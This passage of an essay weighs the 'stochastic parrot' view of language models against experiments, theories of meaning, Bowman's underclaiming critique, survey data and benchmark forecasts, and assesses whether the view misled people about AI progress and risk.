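The researchers first removed stray English from the output of every model except Llama. Showing the models the pairs had a small effect, while asking them to use the pairs had a very large one, except in Llama.

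A second set of rules required an extra verb, marked with the ending "-qw", alongside each ordinary one. In one version, the extra verb also had to be unrelated in meaning to the first. All the models produced double verbs, and the paired verbs were less alike in the version that required unrelated meanings. In the third set, the models had to translate into invented systems, including one whose correct answers shared no characters with the prompt. Some models produced exact matches even in that system. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 distinctive strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts.

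These results make the strong hypothesis very hard to defend for the better models. An account based on which letters occur together can't explain why the same list of letters has such different effects depending on its stated purpose in the prompt.

The evidence is weakest for the kind of system the 2020 paper was about. Llama was the only base model, and its output in the new language did not differ reliably from its output when it had only seen the pairs. It did better on the double verbs and the easier translation, but the translation measure was a weak test because answers only had to be closer to the correct one than random strings were. The paper reporting these results nevertheless says they count against the strong hypothesis "even for base-model LLMs". It also calls them an existence proof and says they do not establish human-like understanding.

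They could not establish that anyway, because a rule written in English and the answer are both text. Zimmerman and colleagues say that if a pattern can be arbitrarily abstract, everything in their paper is pattern matching. Their experiments show that the patterns can be quite abstract, and whether following them counts as grasping meaning depends on how one defines grasping meaning.

### What the word "meaning" covers

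Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between expressions and speakers' intentions, which concern things outside language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue instead that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. Understanding what a prime number is, for instance, largely consists of connecting it properly with division, factors and whole numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds "justice" and "quark" as concepts that people don't learn by direct perception, and notes that text is full of the relations that give such words their meaning.

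Piantadosi and Hill argue that if meaning lies in how a system's internal states relate to each other, then we can't tell whether a model has any from its training data alone and have to examine its internal states. On their definition, experiments like the one on Othello-GPT are evidence about meaning, and Bender and Koller can't rule out before any experiment that a model learns meaning from form alone.

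They are less persuasive when they treat the octopus story as depending on reference, the link between a word and an object. Phrases such as "perpetual motion machine" have meaning but refer to nothing, which is a problem for anyone who equates meaning with reference. But Bender and Koller's definition requires a speaker who is trying to communicate something, and they allowed for that thing to be imaginary.

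The relational view also has trouble with words like "red" or "bear". In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) argues that the meaning of most words is relational and that the demand for grounding is misguided. But Witold Mańczak, the linguist he builds on, held that some words have to be taken as self-evident, since otherwise definitions would be circular. Bender could reasonably ask how a model learns what those words mean. Borchmann also says that nobody requires a calculator to understand what "1+2" truly means before using it. That is a good defense of the usefulness of language models, but Bender could use the same example to argue that correct output doesn't show understanding, since a calculator gets every sum right and hardly anyone thinks it understands them.

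Another reply accepts that words need a link to the world but denies that each speaker has to make that link personally. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it because they belong to a community with a history of using the name. Mandelkern and Linzen, whose work *Agentic Large Language Models* discusses, suggest that language models may inherit reference from that community's texts. This seems to me the most direct challenge to the library story, though it leaves open what makes something a member of the community rather than a record of it.

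Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, gives less weight to theories of meaning. "What counts is use!" he writes. People use language to do things, such as inferring what others think or coordinating on a goal, and a system that does these things well has learned language. He asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are really "credulous dolts" who can't tell competent language from parroting. This argument is weak, because intelligent people also credited ELIZA with understanding. His better argument comes from a short story in which bears discover fire. One could insist that bears aren't the kind of animal that can control fire, so theirs must not be real fire, or reconsider what bears can do.

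*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey, taken before ChatGPT became popular, in which about half of the language technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### What the reply costs

Suppose Bender's definition of meaning is right, and imagine two systems that give identical answers to every possible prompt, one with communicative intents and one without. Only the first would mean anything by its words, but the second could write the same proofs and computer programs, and no text-based test could distinguish them. The definition therefore sets no limit on what a system without meaning can do.

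The claim that language models learn form without meaning implies a limit on what they can do only if some task can't be done without access to meaning. Bender and Koller proposed several such tasks in 2020, and they were wrong about arithmetic. The claim can be kept without assuming that any task requires meaning, but then it gives no reason to expect a model to fail at anything that can be done in text.

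Bender has not dropped them consistently. Her 2026 article discusses translating "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence" into French, where the right pronoun depends on who "they" are. She writes that surface patterns can approximate the answer, but that choosing correctly "in the general case" requires understanding the text and knowing about society. That sounds like a limit on what form alone can achieve. But even if a model got every such sentence right, one could still call its success a very good approximation, and Bender doesn't say what score would change her mind.

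In Toronto she gave a different answer to people who asked how it felt to see her predictions come true: "Those weren't predictions, they were warnings!" That is a fair description of much of the 2021 paper, which warned about harms, but not of the 2020 paper's claim about arithmetic.

People use "stochastic parrot" for several different claims. One is that a model only reproduces shallow statistics of words, and the experiments on Othello and invented languages are strong evidence against it. Another is that a model's abilities are brittle and fail in unfamiliar situations. This varies by model and task, and Vafa's work gives it some support. A third is that there is no communicative intent behind the words, which may be true even of a system that can do almost anything in text. Someone who starts with the third claim can easily assume the first when predicting what a model will fail at,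 then return to the third when the model succeeds.

Bender also makes a claim about responsibility that doesn't depend on any of this. She notes in her slides that synthetic text can enter a conversation "without anyone being accountable for it". A doctor who signs a discharge summary is responsible for its contents, but a model that drafts the same summary isn't, however accurate it is. She wants a person or organisation to take that responsibility, and better models don't remove the need for it.

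## Whether the view misled people about progress and risk

Critics who worry about advanced AI mostly object to what people conclude from the parrot view. They argue that someone who hears that language models only recombine words will expect them to stay weak, and so will see little danger in future ones. If enough researchers, officials and voters think this way, society will be unprepared for strong models. But each step in this argument can fail separately. A person could accept the parrot view and still expect powerful models, or expect weak models and still fear what companies will do with them.

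### Old failures cited as new ones

Bowman, a language technology researcher at New York University, made an early version of the objection in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He argued that his colleagues had reacted to years of hype by making their systems sound less capable than they were.

Bowman's first example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test. The best system they examined fell from 81 points out of 100 to 39. BERT, a newer system, later scored 64 on the same altered passages, and XLNet, a 2019 model, scored 69. Researchers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems", a phrase he found in an award-winning article from 2020.

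BERT then became outdated itself. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing models of this kind from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. On one commonsense test, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time, but he worries that someone reading the literature will compare the newest models' successes with older models' failures and doubt the successes.

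He also criticises both parrot papers, though he is gentler with Bender and Koller. He says Bender and colleagues misleadingly cited results from a test that an algorithm had filtered to be hard, treating them as evidence that no understanding was taking place. He finds Bender and Koller's argument convincing on some definitions of meaning, but says it does not by itself support any prediction about how models do on text-only tasks. He mostly blames the people who cite it. One 2021 paper used the argument to justify a new training technique, although the technique still trained the model only on form.

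Bender and Koller bear some responsibility for people treating a claim about meaning as a claim about ability. The confusion began in their own paper, which also predicted behaviour, including that no pure language model would add three and five.

Bowman argues that underclaiming is dangerous for two reasons. First, a company that can see its system working will stop trusting researchers who say it understands nothing, and will then ignore them when they correctly warn about existing harms such as bias. Second, nobody can prepare for much more capable systems without an accurate picture of the current ones. He considers the arguments for catastrophic risk inconclusive but unrefuted, and notes that the people studying such risks had little contact with language technology researchers, even though both groups were by then working on language models. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure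 should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone built the test to trick it.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, criticize the parrot image itself. They think it suited early language models and was a useful answer to hype. But newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps, test them and correct their own mistakes, so they gain information from their own output, which a parrot does not. The image also stresses that models, like parrots, don't speak as humans do, but that difference doesn't make a model worse at a task. Kempt and Lavie warn that people who know little about the technology may underestimate it and so be more exposed to its risks, and that the image "might dampen the demand for regulation".

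This is a reasonable worry, but they offer no evidence that it has happened. Bowman has evidence for his claim about citations, but none that anyone prepared less as a result.

### Underpredicted compared with whom?

The parrot view may have led people to expect too little, but so did many other views. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey run in May and June 2022, gives some idea of what the field believed just before ChatGPT. It asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. It reports answers from 327 people who had each published at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. They made up about 5% of those eligible, and Americans, and probably Twitter users, were overrepresented.

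| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Tests that use only text can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for practically any important language problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |

As mentioned earlier, about half of researchers thought text alone could be enough (first row). They were therefore evenly split on the parrot view's main claim, and they knew it. They badly misjudged each other's views on scaling, where the 30-point gap in the third row was the largest in the survey. It suggests that many sceptics of scaling overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in it. Half of the respondents also expected that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic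 structure, such as syntax. Bender and her co-authors were not unusual in doubting that scale was the way forward.

The 17% figure doesn't mean that the other 83% failed to foresee ChatGPT. Someone could have expected rapid progress and still disagreed with the statement, because it covered every important problem and allowed only existing techniques. Developers have added new kinds of training since then.

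Forecasts with dates and scores are a better test. In August 2021, five months after the parrot paper appeared, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and the best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by the end of June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results were outside the ranges the forecasters had given a 90% probability.

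Forecasters predicted that the best accuracy on the MATH dataset would be about 52% in June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. The best score was already 94.8% by the start of 2025, according to Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on technical text, produced the 2022 jump. The result fits poorly with the parrot view because the extra training was still text prediction. Minerva's developers searched the training data for the 100 problems it had done best on and did not find them. They also changed the wording and numbers of some problems, and Minerva did no worse.

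By contrast, progress was slower than forecast on one of the other benchmarks, which measured how well systems recognize images altered to fool them. The best system scored 66.6%, against a forecast of 70.4%. This benchmark didn't test language, but the result fits the milder claim that AI systems can improve quickly and remain brittle.

Some forecasters learned from the experience. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares predictions from summer 2022 with the best scores a year later, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The results fell comfortably within the ranges that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd had thought likely, though Steinhardt had slightly overestimated progress on MATH. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

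The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a larger exercise, a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and shorter-term developments. Some were subject experts, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events. Here too, both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

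The 2021 parrot paper gave no dates or scores, so it can't be placed in this ranking. The forecast results also don't separate people who accepted the parrot view from people who did not, so they can't be used to determine whether accepting it made anyone's predictions worse. They do show that surprise at the models of 2022 and 2023 was normal, even among people paid to predict them, so it would be unfair to treat that surprise as a special failure of Bender and her co-authors.

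The parrot view, however, made a different kind of mistake from Hypermind's forecasters, who were wrong about how soon models would solve mathematics problems. Bender and Koller had said that pure language models would not add three and five at all. Forecasters who give a number can measure how wrong they were and adjust, as Steinhardt's improvement illustrates. The 2021 paper's claim that models succeed only at tasks that can be approached through form does not allow this kind of correction.

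### The dangers listed in 2021

Bender and colleagues also tried to anticipate the harms of language models. They expected models to repeat and amplify prejudice, for example by assuming that a doctor is a man. They foresaw services that would write students' term papers and bots that would pose as people on social media. They discussed a study in which GPT-3 wrote in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, and suggested that extremists could fill recruitment forums with such text to make newcomers feel surrounded by like-minded people. They also warned that users could extract personal information from a model's training data, and that larger models were more vulnerable to this.

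Much of this list has proved accurate. Machine-written coursework, which the paper mentioned only in passing, is now an everyday problem for teachers. The paper described these dangers when most people had never used a language model, and none of the dangers requires a model to understand anything.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that fluent machine translation can hide mistakes from readers who can't check the original, and that longer passages could make this worse. Its example was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. The same reasoning applies to chatbots that state false things confidently. Even Kempt and Lavie, who want to abandon the parrot image, grant that it still fits very advanced models in this respect, because nothing ties what the models write to the truth.

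The paper did much worse on what it called "dangerous knowledge". It says people who asked a model for such knowledge would know that the answer was "synthetic and therefore not credible". At most, they could use its clues about the training data to improve their own searches. The example is advice on avoiding tax, so the paper probably wasn't written with hackers in mind. It was also sensible to distrust GPT-3. But "therefore" implies that the answer is unreliable because it is synthetic, when its reliability depends on how good the model is.

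Users don't always have to take a model's answer on trust. A hacker, for example, can run a program that a model wrote and see whether it works. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" leaves out the possibility that a capable model's answer would itself be dangerous.

This omission is part of a pattern. Nearly every danger in the paper arises because a model's text looks right, repeats something from the training data or carries a prejudice into a decision. The paper doesn't discuss models that do harm because they are good at a difficult task. Bowman had warned about this category, the effects that depend on the technology "actually working well", and expected it to grow in importance.

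### Present harms and future ones

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" contains a good answer to the charge of complacency. Its subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", and it concludes that systems designed to mimic humans convincingly "bring risk of extreme harms". It recommends that, before building anything, researchers hold "pre-mortems", meetings in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. It also raises the question of what policies could regulate the models' use. If the industry had taken this advice and stopped racing to build larger models, the systems that now worry safety researchers would probably have arrived later.

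They and their allies also argue that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms that are already happening. The Nation titled its 2024 podcast episode with Gebru *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*. KQED describes Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* together, as critics of the industry's "loftiest claims" who point to the real harms behind the excitement. Hanna made a similar case in *Stop Worrying About AI Doomsday. Worry About This* (2026), a podcast from American University's CECE that covers centralised power, hidden and exploited labour, and environmental costs.

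These harms are real whatever happens later, but it is less clear that concern about the future draws attention away from them. Michael and colleagues analysed which opinions tended to go together and found one cluster that included the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an important concern, worry about the carbon footprint of large models, and opposition to releasing easily misused systems. The cluster accounted for only a small part of the variation in answers, and opinions may not match how funding or newspaper space is divided. Still, it suggests that many researchers who took the more distant risk seriously also took the present ones seriously.

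The argument about attention also can't show how dangerous future systems will be. If they could cause a catastrophe, other harms are no reason to ignore that risk. Someone who calls the danger a distraction has to think it unlikely or remote, and needs a reason for thinking so. If the reason is that language models are only parrots, the safety objection applies in full.

The same survey provides some evidence for the first step of the objection, that doubts about understanding tend to go with doubts about progress. Respondents who thought a text-only model could understand language were more likely to see recent progress as a step towards AGI. The correlation was 0.42 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), the second strongest between questions from different parts of the survey. Whether either belief caused the other is unknown.

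The second step, from doubts about models to a lack of concern, has weaker support. Overall, 36% of respondents thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Among women the figure was 46%, although only 37% of women thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 58% of men. Another cluster of opinions combined the beliefs that much of the field's research was on the wrong track and that catastrophe was plausible. Group averages don't show how any one person reasons, but they do show that scepticism about the technology can coexist with fear of it. One possible reason is that a system that understands nothing might seem especially dangerous in charge of something important.

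The claim that models have no access to meaning therefore doesn't imply that they are safe, and the 2021 paper as a whole doesn't treat them as safe. To conclude that the risk is low, someone must also believe that there are things models will be unable to do. Bender and Koller made a claim of this kind in 2020, and the passage on dangerous knowledge relies on one. The phrase encourages this belief much more readily in popular use, because "just a stochastic parrot" sounds like a statement about ability. Someone who has met only the phrase won't know that it comes from a paper warning about language models.
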